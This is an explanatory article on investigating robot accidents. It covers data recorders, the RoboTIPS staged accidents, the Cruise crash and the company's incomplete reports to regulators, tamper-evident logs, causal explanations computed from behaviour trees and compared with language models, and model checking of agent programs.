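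The entries also record the software's classifications rather than the scene, so a missing entry for the left side does not mean that nothing stood there. The first camera still is more useful, because it may show the frame against the left wall even though the software never recognised it. But everything in a robot data record is optional apart from sizes, times and the checksum, so a maker could leave out the camera images. Read literally, the draft would allow a recorder that stores no sensor readings or decisions.

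An investigator would also want the clearance setting, the travel times that the planner compared and the robot's position in the building, but the 2022 draft has no dedicated field for any of them. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper from the same project, lists position among the things a recorder should store. In the 2022 draft, these facts can go only in the maker-defined field, so the maker decides whether its own settings appear in the record.

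Even the time stamps need checking. In the draft's sample log, a "Run" command appears between entries for 08:40:38 and 08:40:40 but is stamped 08:40:27.1, the same time as an earlier "Halt" command. This is probably a copying mistake. After a real accident, an investigator would have to work out whether somebody had restarted the robot immediately or about twelve seconds later.

### Putting the log beside the witnesses

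The researchers who proposed the recorder meant it to be used alongside witnesses and experts in an accident investigation, not to settle the matter by itself. In *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*, Webb, Jirotka and colleagues describe a robot that would use its recorded data to explain its own behaviour, and add that investigators would not treat this account as neutral or accept it at face value. They attribute the safety benefit to the investigation as a whole.

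*Robot Accident Investigation* uses why-because analysis. Investigators gather evidence, list the events that happened and those that should have happened but did not, and connect causes to effects in a graph. They check each connection by asking whether the effect would have happened without the cause. The data recorder's log can supply timestamped events for the graph, but somebody has to judge what would have happened otherwise.

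In an invented accident, Rose, an elderly woman, falls while reaching into a high cupboard, and her care robot fails to call for help. The log shows that the robot kept losing its connection to her smart home's hub, that its sensors were producing bad data, and that it had asked aloud for help with the connection. It contains no record of the fall. The investigators can tell from the log that the sensor data were wrong, but they learn the likely reason from a cleaner, who says she regularly wipes the robot with disinfectant. They conclude that this has almost certainly damaged the sensors. They also decide that the robot did not cause the fall, and that its failure to raise the alarm was a second accident with its own causes.

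The same group then staged accidents with real robots in a project called RoboTIPS. *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) describes a pilot of the care-robot story in which five colleagues played the victim, neighbour, paramedic, cleaner and house manager. Two more volunteers investigated without knowing the plot. They inspected the scene and the robot, read the log and interviewed the others, whose testimony was "not always reliable". According to RoboTIPS (2025), investigators correctly worked out the robot's role in the pilot and in the full version in July 2022. In June 2023 the project staged another investigation, this time without acting out the incident. In the story, a software virus had changed a robot dog's behaviour, which distressed the girl who owned it. Investigators again found the cause from the log and interviews.

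The organisers of a staged accident know what happened, so they can check the investigators' conclusions. But these were single demonstrations, and no second team tried to solve the same case without the log. The demonstrations show that investigators can use a recorder successfully, but they don't measure how much it improves the investigators' conclusions.

### The exoskeleton accident

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes the project's third staged accident, which involved a powered frame that a worker wears on the arms to help with lifting. Its recorder stored twelve values once a second. Six covered the electrical activity of the wearer's arm muscles and the resulting commands to the elbow motors. The other six were the position, torque and temperature of each elbow.

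In the story, Paul, a warehouse worker, argues with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Mike claims Paul used the exoskeleton's extra strength to push him, and Paul denies it. Paul goes back to work alone. A box falls on his face, and he later tells investigators that the exoskeleton stopped responding and kept him from raising his hands.

The log was most useful for the second accident. All its values dropped to zero when Paul fell, and the investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power. They were right, because the organisers had planned the disconnection. But the paper acknowledges that a fault in the recorder could also produce a row of zeros. It recommends adding a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot has power and is working.

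The investigators could not determine whether Paul had pushed Mike, and they reported low confidence. The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, which counted in Paul's favour, but a real, unplanned fault had kept the muscle readings out of the log. Better muscle data might not have settled the question, because the recorder measured the elbows, and a man can shove somebody with his shoulder or lean into him without bending his elbows much. The data also would not have shown whether Paul meant to do it.

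The investigators had no exoskeleton expert on their team and found the data hard to interpret. Afterwards they thought they should have read the log before the interviews so they could ask better questions. They also saw a danger in this, because a log can be persuasive even when it is incomplete. An investigator who has already seen "obstacle detected" might spend the interviews asking about the trolley and never ask what stood on the left.

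### When a neural network makes the decision

A recorder can store a decision program's meaningful internal states, such as which condition in a behaviour tree failed or which plan an agent adopted. The claim in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* is fairly plausible for a robot that runs such a program, if the recorder captures every relevant state and software can turn those states into an explanation. A vision-language-action model's internal states are long lists of numbers. A recorder could save every number without anyone being able to tell which one stands for "walking frame" or "too narrow".

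*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) argues that investigators cannot reconstruct why robots that run on deep learning made particular decisions. It also notes that common tools for explaining a single prediction do not recover the sequence of decisions that led to an incident. Its proposed measures include whether independent investigators can trace the evidence behind a decision and reconstruct the decision from the stored records.

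A data recorder can preserve the material for an experiment on a learned policy. *Inspect Robots* (2026) presents robot evaluation software that stores the configuration of each trial, every observation the policy received, every group of movements it produced and the reason the trial ended. With the same model and any random settings it used, engineers could feed it the stored observations again, then change one and see whether the movement changes. A log of outputs alone would not allow this. The recorded reason for a trial ending might be a collision or a time limit, which does not explain why the robot moved as it did.

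The draft standard's "reason" field poses a particular risk because a maker could fill it with a sentence from a language model, such as "moved left to give the resident room". The recorder would store the sentence and its time correctly, and an investigator could prove that the software had produced it. The investigator still wouldn't know whether the resident's presence had affected the movement.

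### The Cruise crash of October 2023

A crash in San Francisco shows how a vehicle's software and the company that runs it can each give a wrong account of the same event. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

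Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate the company's conduct and the engineering consultancy Exponent to examine the vehicle, and published their findings in January 2024. The software had classified the collision as a side impact, and it was designed to make the taxi pull over after such an impact rather than stay where it was. Exponent found that a left-side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them as part of a person.

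A log of only the software's conclusions could have read "side impact, pulling over". It would have correctly recorded why the vehicle moved, but been wrong about what had happened in the street. The engineers could identify the mistake because the vehicle had also stored images and other sensor data to compare with the classification.

Cruise's account also went wrong, although the staff who met regulators the day after the crash had video of the dragging and knew about it. In its order of 24 October 2023 suspending Cruise's driverless permits, the California Department of Motor Vehicles said that the video it had seen ended when the taxi first stopped, and that it learned of the later movement from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel's report largely accepted this, but found that poor internet connections had probably kept some officials from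 seeing the video clearly, and that Cruise's staff had relied on it instead of describing the dragging aloud. The report did not find that they had set out to deceive regulators, but it criticised the company's leadership and its adversarial attitude towards regulators.

Cruise's early written crash reports also left out the dragging. In September 2024, the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty for the omission under a consent order with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. In November 2024, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine.

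Better object recognition might have prevented the dragging, but it would not have made the company's reports complete. To get a complete account, regulators needed the recording itself, rather than the company's summary or a video played over a poor connection.

### Keeping the record out of the maker's hands

Outsiders can rely on a log only if they can tell whether somebody has changed it. In the draft standard, Winfield and colleagues specify a non-cryptographic checksum, which is suitable for catching accidental damage. It cannot reliably reveal tampering, because anyone who deliberately edits a record can calculate a matching checksum.

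A stronger method links the records with a cryptographic hash, a function H that turns any data into a short code in such a way that nobody can feasibly find different data with the same code. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the records, the recorder calculates

hₖ = H(rₖ, hₖ₋₁)

Each code depends on its record and on the code before it. If someone alters the entry for 14:32:10, its code changes and so does every later one. The maker could still recalculate the whole chain, so an outside party has to hold a copy of a recent code. The maker could also keep two internally consistent chains from the start and show one to the regulator and the other to the court. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes tamper-evident logs for software agents, acknowledges that checking a single log cannot detect this. Someone has to compare the copies that different people received.

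None of this protects against data that is already false when it is recorded. *The Role of Vehicles in Digital Forensic Investigations* (2026) warns that drivers, owners, attackers, insiders and remote operators may all try to manipulate or suppress evidence. Besides hash checks, it recommends preserving data early, looking for independent corroboration and asking whether the recorded events are physically plausible. In the corridor example, investigators could compare the recorded wheel speeds with the robot's final position or with footage from a ceiling camera.

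Recorders have limited space, so their data needs to be preserved early. Under the draft standard, a full recorder overwrites its oldest entries. One of the draft's sample records gives a total of 400 stored entries, which would cover a little over thirteen minutes at one entry every two seconds. If the care robot continued its rounds after the collision, it could overwrite the evidence before anybody asked for it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers of software agents keep complete activity logs for an initial period, extend that period when an incident needs investigation, and be ready to share the logs with investigators. A robot could also lock its recent records automatically after a hard stop, though that would not help if it never detected the collision.

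A care home might hold the recorder but be unable to read it without the maker's software and code list. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield and colleagues note that investigators of self-driving car crashes have needed manufacturers to supply data from proprietary recorders. They propose a team with an independent leader, two independent experts, a manager from the place where the accident happened and one of the maker's senior engineers. The engineer's knowledge is useful, but the independent experts should be able to open the original file and check the engineer's reading of it. As in aviation, the proposal separates investigations meant to improve safety from those that assign blame, which gives witnesses less reason to protect themselves, but the maker still has a commercial interest in a favourable finding.

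### Rules and standards

Rules for vehicles are more specific than those for robots in general. United Nations Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane-keeping systems, requires a device that records events such as the system's activation, its requests for the driver to take over and its emergency manoeuvres. These records help establish whether the person or the system was driving, but they do not explain the system's choices. In the United States, a federal regulation called Part 563 specifies what an event data recorder must store if a carmaker fits one, but does not require carmakers to fit one. In December 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule extending the required recording period from five seconds before a crash to twenty, and raising the sampling rate from twice a second to ten times a second, which is twenty times the default rate in the draft standard for social robots.

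Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to support the automatic recording of events over their lifetime, in enough detail to identify risky situations and trace how the system functioned, according to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026). Article 19 covers how long companies must keep the logs. An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Whether the care robot would fall under these duties depends on how the Act classifies it. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* claims that most robots now in use could not meet the logging requirement.

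The engineering association IEEE also has a published standard on transparency, IEEE 7001-2021. The RoboTIPS bibliography, *publications and useful links*, lists it as issued in 2022, following a 2021 paper on the proposal. The standard defines levels of transparency for several groups, including users and accident investigators, so a buyer can specify the level a robot must reach. It is voluntary, so a care home that wants a recorder that outsiders can read would have to require this in the purchase contract.

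## Explanations computed from a readable decision program

A recording shows what a robot did on one occasion. If the robot runs a readable decision program, software can also rerun parts of it with different inputs to find out what would have changed the action. Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2026) outline a way to do this for behaviour trees in *Causal Explanations for Robot Decisions and Beliefs*, having published the method in detail the year before.

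### One tick of a behaviour tree

When a tick reaches a node in a behaviour tree, the node runs and returns a value to its parent. An action returns Success if it has finished, Failure if it could not finish, and Running if it needs more time. A condition returns Success if it is true and Failure if it is false. The method also uses a fourth value, Invalid, for nodes that did not run.

Suppose the care robot has a small tree with a Fallback node at the root. On the tick when it decides to go left, the nodes might behave like this:

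| Node | Parent | Ran? | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback: get down the corridor | none | yes | Running |
| Sequence: go straight | Fallback | yes | Failure |
| Condition: the way ahead is clear | Sequence | yes | Failure |
| Action: drive on | Sequence | no | Invalid |
| Action: choose a way round | Fallback | yes, and chose left | Running |
| Action: stop and call staff | Fallback | no | Invalid |

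The trolley makes the condition false. A Sequence stops at its first failure, so it returns Failure without running "drive on". The Fallback then tries its next child, which compares the two routes, chooses the left one and returns Running while the robot moves. The Fallback stops there too, without reaching the option of calling staff.

Software can build simple explanations from this structure alone. *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich) mentions earlier work by Han and colleagues that sorted a tree's nodes into goals, subgoals, steps and actions. A robot could then say that it was choosing a way round "in order to get down the corridor". This gives the action's purpose but does not explain why the robot chose the left path over the day room.

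### From the tree to a causal model

The method of Love, Andriella and Alenyà starts with a detailed memory of the run. Whenever a node runs, the software stores its return value, any action it chose, and any change in the variables that describe the robot and its surroundings. The memory counts time in node executions rather than seconds, so it cannot miss a decision between samples, as the corridor log missed the collision, but it still contains only what the program registered.

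The software then converts the tree into a causal model: a graph with arrows from causes to effects, and a rule for calculating each variable from its causes. Each node i has a variable Eᵢ for whether it ran and a variable rᵢ for what it returned. An action node also has dᵢ, the action it chose. The tree supplies many of the rules. The root always runs, and a leftmost child runs whenever its parent does. For any other child, let j be the sibling immediately to its left. Then:

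- Under a Sequence, Eᵢ is true only if rⱼ = Success.
- Under a Fallback, Eᵢ is true only if rⱼ = Failure.

The designers must supply the rest, which the researchers call domain knowledge. For each leaf, the designers list the variables it reads, the variables it can change and the actions it can choose. They also state how the variables affect one another, for example that a person's confusion influences their engagement. Because a leaf may change a variable it has just read, the model keeps separate "before" and "after" versions so that an effect can't become its own cause.

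The designers do not have to describe how each leaf makes its decision, because the software runs the leaf's own code to determine what it would have done with other inputs. The same code produces both the action and its explanation, which is a good reason to expect the explanation to be faithful. This method works only if the code is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same inputs.

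### Searching for what would have produced B

A question has the form why(A, B), where A is what happened and B is the contrast. For the corridor, it might be why(left, day room). The software replays its memory up to the decision and ignores any variable that could not have influenced that decision. It then tries each remaining variable at every other value it could have had, dividing continuous quantities into steps. Each trial is an intervention in which the software sets the variable, recalculates everything that depends on it, and checks whether the result is B. If so, the variable's real value counts as a reason for A.

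In the corridor replays described earlier, removing the trolley made the robot drive straight on instead of doing B, which was to go through the day room, so the search does not return the trolley as a reason. The other three changes all produced B, so naming the contrast eliminates only one of the four original accounts.

If no single change produces B, the software tries changing two variables at once, then three, up to a limit. It can therefore deal with a robot that had two sufficient reasons to turn, such as a trolley and a resident. The number of trials grows quickly, though. With N variables that each have R alternative values, there are

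C(N, D) × Rᴰ

ways to change D of them, where C(N, D) is the number of ways to pick D variables from N. Even with one alternative value each, 177 variables can form 15,576 pairs. The search stops at the smallest number of changes that works and returns every explanation of that size. So if it finds a single fact that would have made the difference, it won't report a pair of facts that would also have done so.

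The researchers applied the method to a simulated memory exercise, in which a social robot gives a person a sequence to remember and repeat. After each attempt, a node called RepeatOrEnd decides whether to give the same sequence again, based on inputs that include the person's errors, engagement and frustration. Suppose the robot estimates frustration at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 and ends the task. To answer the question why(End, Repeat), the software lowers the frustration value, runs the node again, and finds that the node would have chosen Repeat at 0.7 or below. The robot can then say, "I ended the task because your frustration was 0.8. At 0.7 or below, I would have repeated the sequence."

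If the software tried values in steps of 0.1, the exact switching point could be anywhere between 0.7 and 0.8. The person can also ask why the frustration value was 0.8, and the software can search again, going back to earlier ticks if necessary. The answer will explain only the robot's estimate, and the person may not have been frustrated. Love and colleagues suggest that future versions should say "I thought you were frustrated", so that the listener can notice a wrong estimate and correct it.

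Engineers can ask a planner similar questions. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review of causal methods, describes how Krarup and colleagues turn a contrast into a constraint and solve the planning problem again. For the care robot, the constraint would be "go through the day room". The planner would then produce its best plan for that route, and the software could report that this plan was four seconds slower.

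### What target recovery measures

To test the search, the researchers generated 450 random combinations of behaviour trees and rules for the surroundings. The trees had 2, 4 or 8 leaves, and 4, 8 or 12 true-or-false variables described the situation. The researchers ran each tree once, then changed one starting variable and ran it again. If the behaviour differed, they asked the software why the first new event happened instead of the original one. Their measure, target recovery, is the share of these questions for which the explanations included the altered variable.

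In 1,113 of 1,800 comparisons, the change did not affect the behaviour, so there was nothing to explain. In the other 687, the software recovered the altered variable every time. The search took 0.03 seconds on average and 0.37 seconds at most.

The memory exercise was a harder test, with a tree of 33 nodes and a causal model of 177 variables and 406 arrows. The researchers compared a typical simulated user with four others who each differed in one trait, having either high frustration or no attention, no reactivity or no memory. Behaviour changed in 196 of 200 comparisons, and the software again recovered the altered variable every time, in 1.3 seconds at most.

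These perfect scores are not very surprising, because each pair of runs started with only one difference. If the causal model matches the program, undoing that difference should restore the original behaviour, and the search tries all single changes before more complicated ones. A mistake in building the model or replaying the memory could still have caused a miss, but none occurred in 883 comparisons, so the test is good evidence that the software does what its designers intended.

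The evaluation leaves much untested. The researchers gave the software the same rules that governed the simulation, so the scores do not show how it performs when designers misunderstand the robot's surroundings. They changed one variable at a time, so the scores are weak evidence of how the software handles joint causes. They also fixed the random noise in advance to make the simulation deterministic, which no one can do in a care home. An explanation set counts as a success if it contains the altered variable, even alongside a dozen others, so target recovery does not measure whether the robot would mention the most useful cause.

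### Language models with the same information

The researchers also gave the memory-exercise questions to two language models, phi4 (14 billion parameters) and a version of DeepSeek-R1 (32 billion). Each model received a description of the task, the tree, the domain knowledge, the full memory of the run, and examples of correct explanations from other runs. The researchers used a "simple" prompt to request one reason and a "complete" prompt to request several, each with a counterfactual.

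| Method | Usable explanations | Altered variable recovered | Valid reasons | Runs with an invented variable | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi4, simple | 190 | 6% | 4% | 188 | 2.3 s |
| phi4, complete | 195 | 20% | 22% | 161 | 4.3 s |
| DeepSeek-R1, simple | 195 | 45% | 59% | 8 | 14.3 s |
| DeepSeek-R1, complete | 179 | 53% | 53% | 31 | 23.8 s |
| Causal search | 196 | 100% | all, by definition | 0 | 0.5 s |

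A reason counted as valid if the causal search also returned it. The first row makes sense only if phi4 often gave several reasons when the prompt asked for one, since it invented a variable in nearly every run but still recovered the altered one in some of them. When the models named a valid variable, they often got its value wrong. DeepSeek-R1 gave the right value 58% of the time with the simple prompt and 21% with the complete one.

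The researchers attribute the errors to three weaknesses in the language models. They argue that the models cannot reliably connect causes to effects, particularly when other events come between them, and think the models had trouble finding the right values in a long memory. They also cite hallucination, the tendency to produce false or nonsensical statements. Some of the names the models invented were close to real ones, such as "UserEngagementLevel" for "UserEngagement", but others, such as "SequenceEffectiveness", had no counterpart in the program.

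The experiment does not separate these causes, though the wrong values support the second, because the correct values were in the prompt and a model needed only to copy them. The results may also understate what language models can do. Both models were small enough to run on a single graphics card, and much larger models may not make the same errors at the same rate. The researchers acknowledge that a chain of models with separate tasks might have done better than one model with one large prompt.

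*HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test on a physical robot in a studio apartment. Each part of the robot's software had its own explainer. An adapted version of the causal search covered the robot's skill of asking people for help, while phi4 was used to generate explanations of navigation and task planning from the relevant logs. A selector chose the explainer for each question. The researchers staged 20 situations, such as a blocked path or a person who refused to help, and varied the instructions and questions to obtain 180 explanations from each method.

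An explanation counted as accurate if it identified the root cause and contained nothing false. Three of the authors judged the explanations without knowing which method produced them. The system with separate explainers was accurate 93% of the time, against 66% for phi4 working alone with the same information. Phi4 also contributed to the better system, so the result doesn't cleanly compare computed explanations with language models. However, phi4 alone had particular difficulty with the skill that the causal search covered.

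A third method ran every explainer and used phi4 to merge the answers. It found the root cause 92% of the time but was accurate in only 67% of cases, because it often added something false. For example, when the robot couldn't move because it was charging, the method correctly gave that reason but falsely added that the robot's plan had been wrong. Irrelevant material seems to give a language model more chances to make mistakes.

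These results favour computing the reason first and using a language model only to phrase it. The phrasing still needs checking, because a model could turn "the program estimated your frustration at 0.8" into "you were getting upset", which keeps the robot's reason but presents an estimate as a fact about the person.

### Facts that the designers leave out

The quality of a computed explanation depends on the domain knowledge behind it. The researchers show that if designers omit a link between two variables, the search may miss the earlier one and everything that influenced it. Suppose the care robot's designers forget to record that the node "choose a way round" reads the clearance setting. The software will still use the clearance and calculate the node's decisions correctly. But the search will never try a different clearance, so no explanation will include the clearance as a reason.

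Similarly, the search cannot vary a number that a programmer has written into a node's code unless the designers make it a variable. In the memory exercise, the robot states the frustration level at which it would have acted differently, but gives the person's frustration as the reason. Somebody presumably chose that level, so "I ended the task because the designers set the limit below 0.8" would be equally true, and it would direct attention to the designers.

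Designers can also stop the search from changing particular variables. The researchers reasonably excluded the sequence itself and the numbers that controlled random noise, since an explanation such as "the random seed was 12" would not help anyone. But a maker could use the same option to keep its own settings out of every explanation. Along with the explanation, an investigator should therefore ask for the list of variables and any restrictions on the search. Formal proof can establish properties of the program, but it would not show that this list was fair.

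The method of Cao and colleagues depends on its designers in a similar way. The designers list the assumptions on which a robot's success depends and write a check for each. A statistical model then learns from past trials how the check results relate to success. In one simulated trial, a robot arranging blocks had an estimated 5% chance of success. The software reported that the chance would have been 75% if one violated assumption, "setup grippable", had been satisfied. Cao and colleagues obtained that figure by flipping the result of the check and asking the statistical model for a new prediction, without rerunning the robot. The model had learned from 47 trials which results tended to occur together, so making the blocks easier to grip might not raise the chance of success to 75%. The explanation also could not include any assumption that the designers had not listed.

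### Choosing among correct explanations

In the tests on random trees, the causal search returned 3.7 explanations on average and as many as 14. In the memory exercise, it averaged 9.7, with a maximum of 37. All of them were correct under the model, since each described a change that would have produced B. The number depended partly on how many nodes a variable affected. Frustration directly affected one node, and questions about the frustrated user produced about one explanation on average. Memory affected five, and questions about the user with no memory produced nearly 19.

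A robot cannot recite 37 reasons, so it needs a rule for choosing among them, and that rule can make a correct account one-sided. The simplest rule is to choose at random, which is neutral but may well be useless to the listener. Love, Andriella and Alenyà's *What Would I Do If...?* used this rule for a robot left in the entrance hall of a university building for four days. The robot decided whom to greet using measures such as people's distance and gaze. It then showed 92 participants a description of its decision, either alone, with a reason, or with a reason and a counterfactual.

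Participants in that study also predicted what the robot would do in a similar situation, scoring 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. Those who saw only the decision averaged 0.06, those who also saw a reason averaged 0.23, and those who saw a counterfactual as well averaged 0.03. These differences are small compared with the variation between participants, so I would not draw strong conclusions from them alone.

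 They do suggest that a robot might do better to speak the reason and store the counterfactual for anyone who wants to check it.

Other rules could select explanations more deliberately, for example by favoring facts close to the decision in the causal model or changes that are likely in practice. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* notes an emphasis on "actionable" explanations, in which both the altered situation and the alternative action are physically possible. That requirement seems harmless, but a designer might go further and favor changes that the listener could make. In the corridor, staff might be able to shorten the day-room route by leaving a door open, while only the maker could change the clearance. The explanations given to a nurse would then always mention the route and leave out the clearance setting.

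A language model could also make the choice. In *Neurosymbolic Explanation Selection in Robotics*, a model receives a question, picks the most relevant steps of the robot's plan, and combines the logs attached to them into an answer. The researchers tested this offline on 180 questions about six plans. Such an answer could still favour one party by leaving out log entries, even if every entry it included was genuine. The swap test described earlier, in which engineers change who set the clearance and keep everything else the same, would work on this kind of selector as well as on a fixed rule.

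Whichever rule the maker adopts, the software can save the full set of explanations alongside the one the robot gave. Thirty-seven reasons are too many to say aloud but take up very little space in a log, and an investigator could see which ones the robot left out.

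## Proving that a decision program reasons as specified

A computed explanation covers one decision that the robot has already made. Before the robot enters service, engineers can ask whether any run of its program could lead to a decision that its specification forbids. Tests cover only some runs, but model checking covers all of them if the program has a finite number of possible states and the computer can check them in a reasonable time.

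### What an agent program contains

Much of this work uses belief-desire-intention agents, which keep their reasons in explicit lists. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, define beliefs as the agent's information about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. The programmer also writes plans of the form

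trigger : guard ← body

The trigger is an event, such as the arrival of a new belief or goal. The guard is a condition that the agent's beliefs must meet, and the body lists the steps to take. In a plan for the care robot, the trigger might be a new goal of delivering a tray, the guard the belief that the way ahead is clear, and the body the command to drive on.

"The robot believes that a person is near" means only that the program's list of beliefs contains or implies the statement "a person is near", whether or not anybody is there.

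### Stating a requirement

Engineers write the requirement in temporal logic, a notation for claims about how a program behaves over time. When the program is an agent, they add operators for its beliefs and intentions.

| Symbol | In words | True when |
|---|---|---|
| □p | always p | p holds now and at every later moment of the run |
| ◇p | eventually p | p holds now or at some later moment |
| B p | the robot believes p | p follows from its list of beliefs |
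| I p | the robot intends p | p is one of its goals, and it has selected a plan for achieving p |

"Always, if the robot believes that a person is near, it does not intend to move fast" then becomes

□(B near → ¬I fast)

where → means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". The position of ¬ matters. ¬B near means that the robot lacks the belief that someone is near, while B ¬near means that it believes nobody is. A robot with a broken camera may have neither belief.

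A robot that never left its charging station would satisfy this requirement. Engineers therefore add "eventually" requirements, such as ◇B delivered, to make sure the program also does its job.

### Checking the corridor robot by hand

Suppose the care robot has three true-or-false beliefs: that the way ahead is clear, that it is late, and that a person is near. If it does not believe that the way is clear, it waits. Otherwise it follows two rules:

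- If late, move fast.
- If a person is near, move slowly.

If neither rule applies, it moves at its ordinary speed. Three beliefs give 2³ = 8 states.

| State | Way clear | Late | Person near | Intention under the two rules | Intention after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | wait | wait |
| 2 | no | no | yes | wait | wait |
| 3 | no | yes | no | wait | wait |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | wait | wait |
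| 5 | yes | no | no | ordinary speed | ordinary speed |
| 6 | yes | no | yes | slow | slow |
| 7 | yes | yes | no | fast | fast |
| 8 | yes | yes | yes | fast and slow | slow |

Only state 8 breaks the requirement. Both rules apply in that state, so the robot adopts both intentions, and one of them is to move fast although a person is nearby. A programmer who tested each rule separately would have found nothing wrong. Giving the rule about people priority fixes the fault, because the robot then adopts only the intention to move slowly when both rules apply. On a second check, the robot waits or moves slowly in all four states with a person nearby, so the requirement holds.

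That solves the problem only if the robot chooses its intention again at every step. Suppose instead that it keeps an intention until it reaches the end of the corridor. It starts in state 7, late and alone, and adopts the intention to move fast. A resident then steps out of a doorway. The robot is now in state 8 but still intends to move fast, and the priority doesn't help because it applies only when the robot chooses a new intention. A model checker would find this run, because it treats beliefs and intentions together as the state and follows every possible change from one state to the next. The programmer could then add a plan that drops the intention to move fast as soon as the robot believes a person is near.

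The requirement that the robot eventually believes it has reached the end of the corridor fails for a different reason. In one possible run, the robot never believes that the way is clear, so it waits forever. Engineers can prove a conditional version that states its assumptions explicitly: if the way never stays blocked forever and the wheels work, the robot eventually believes that it has arrived.

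### Searching a real program

Dennis and colleagues automated this kind of search with a tool called Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF). It runs the agent's program in a modified Java environment that saves points it can return to. Wherever the run could continue in more than one way, AJPF tries one, then goes back and tries the others. It searches the program itself, whereas many model checkers search a simplified model of the software. This is slower but removes the risk that the model differs from the program.

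The robot's sensors cause much of the branching. Engineers list the beliefs that the sensors could produce, and AJPF supplies every combination of them each time the agent acts, which gives 2ⁿ possibilities for n true-or-false inputs. Some combinations could never occur in a real building. Including them makes a successful proof stronger, but a violation the tool finds may be impossible in practice.

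The method's first example was a simple robot that searched a grid of nine squares for a buried person. AJPF confirmed that whenever the robot believed it could leave, it also believed either that it had found the person or that the area was empty. AJPF also confirmed that a robot that never believed it saw anyone would eventually believe it had visited all nine squares.

The second example was a more serious test, because the researchers had written the satellite control program without planning to verify it. They had already tried it in simulation and on laboratory hardware. The satellites had to take up positions in a formation and switch to a spare fuel line if a thruster failed.

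| What the agent eventually or always believes | Conditions | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| It eventually believes that it is holding its position | No thruster fails; planning and movement succeed | 33 | 10 s |
| The same | One thruster can fail; planning, movement and repairs succeed | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| It eventually believes that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | Three thrusters can fail; planning succeeds | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
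| The coordinating agent eventually believes that the group has formed a line | All four satellites respond | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| The coordinating agent never believes that it has given one satellite two positions | None | 1,563 | 10 min 53 s |

The researchers ran these checks on a dual-core laptop. The time taken did not depend only on the number of states, because some states required the program to do much more reasoning than others. The growth from 33 states to 16,609 still shows the main practical obstacle, state explosion. When the researchers tried to add repair conditions for the other two thrusters to the second property, the search became too large to set up in a reasonable time, so they proved that property only for failures of one thruster.

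Model checking also revealed gaps that the earlier tests had missed. For example, the program had no suitable plan if a report of a broken thruster arrived after it had aborted the manoeuvre, or if a thruster it had just repaired was reported broken again. The researchers added the missing plans. Like the case of the resident stepping out of the doorway, these faults depend on information arriving at an awkward moment, which a tester might easily never produce.

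### Programs that rank harms

The same tool can check programs that choose the least harmful action. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, applied it to a consequence engine, a module that predicts the outcome of each available action and rejects the more harmful ones. Winfield, Blum and Liu had built the original engine for small wheeled robots, with other robots standing in for people heading towards a hole. The robot could save a "person" by moving into their path to make them turn aside. It always succeeded with one person, but with two it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

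Dennis and colleagues rewrote the engine and placed it in a simulated grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. At each step, each of two simulated people had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The researchers used AJPF to prove that the robot always reached its own destination. They could not prove that the people never fell in, because one of them often did. Sometimes the hole lay between the robot and the person, leaving the robot no safe straight path. The researchers therefore proved the narrower property that if the robot believed a person was in danger and that it had a safe path to them, it would never believe that they had fallen into the hole.

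They then exported the program to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. The first person never fell into the hole, but the second did with a probability of 0.71875, even though the program satisfied the property about rescue. This was largely because of how the program chose between squares that it ranked as equally good. The robot's first move always took it to the same far corner, which left the hole between it and the second person. According to the researchers, a random choice among equivalent squares would have given a different result.

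A further check did not use the grid. The engine chose among four unnamed actions, each of which could lead to any combination of four outcomes: a human or the robot falling into the hole, and a human or the robot colliding with something. That makes 16 sets of outcomes for each action and 16⁴ = 65,536 combinations across the four actions. AJPF proved that if the engine selected an action that it predicted would put a human in the hole, it had predicted the same for every alternative. This shows that the engine applied its ranking correctly, given its predictions. Those predictions came from simulating only one action ahead, so the engine could still choose an action that left it with only harmful options afterwards.

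ETHAN, a belief-desire-intention agent, applies a similar test to whole plans. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes how it handles exceptional circumstances for an uncrewed aircraft. A separate planner proposes plans and marks each with any principles it would violate. ETHAN then ranks the plans under an ethical policy, which orders the principles for that situation. Model checking showed that the agent chose a plan that violated a principle only because the other available plans were worse.

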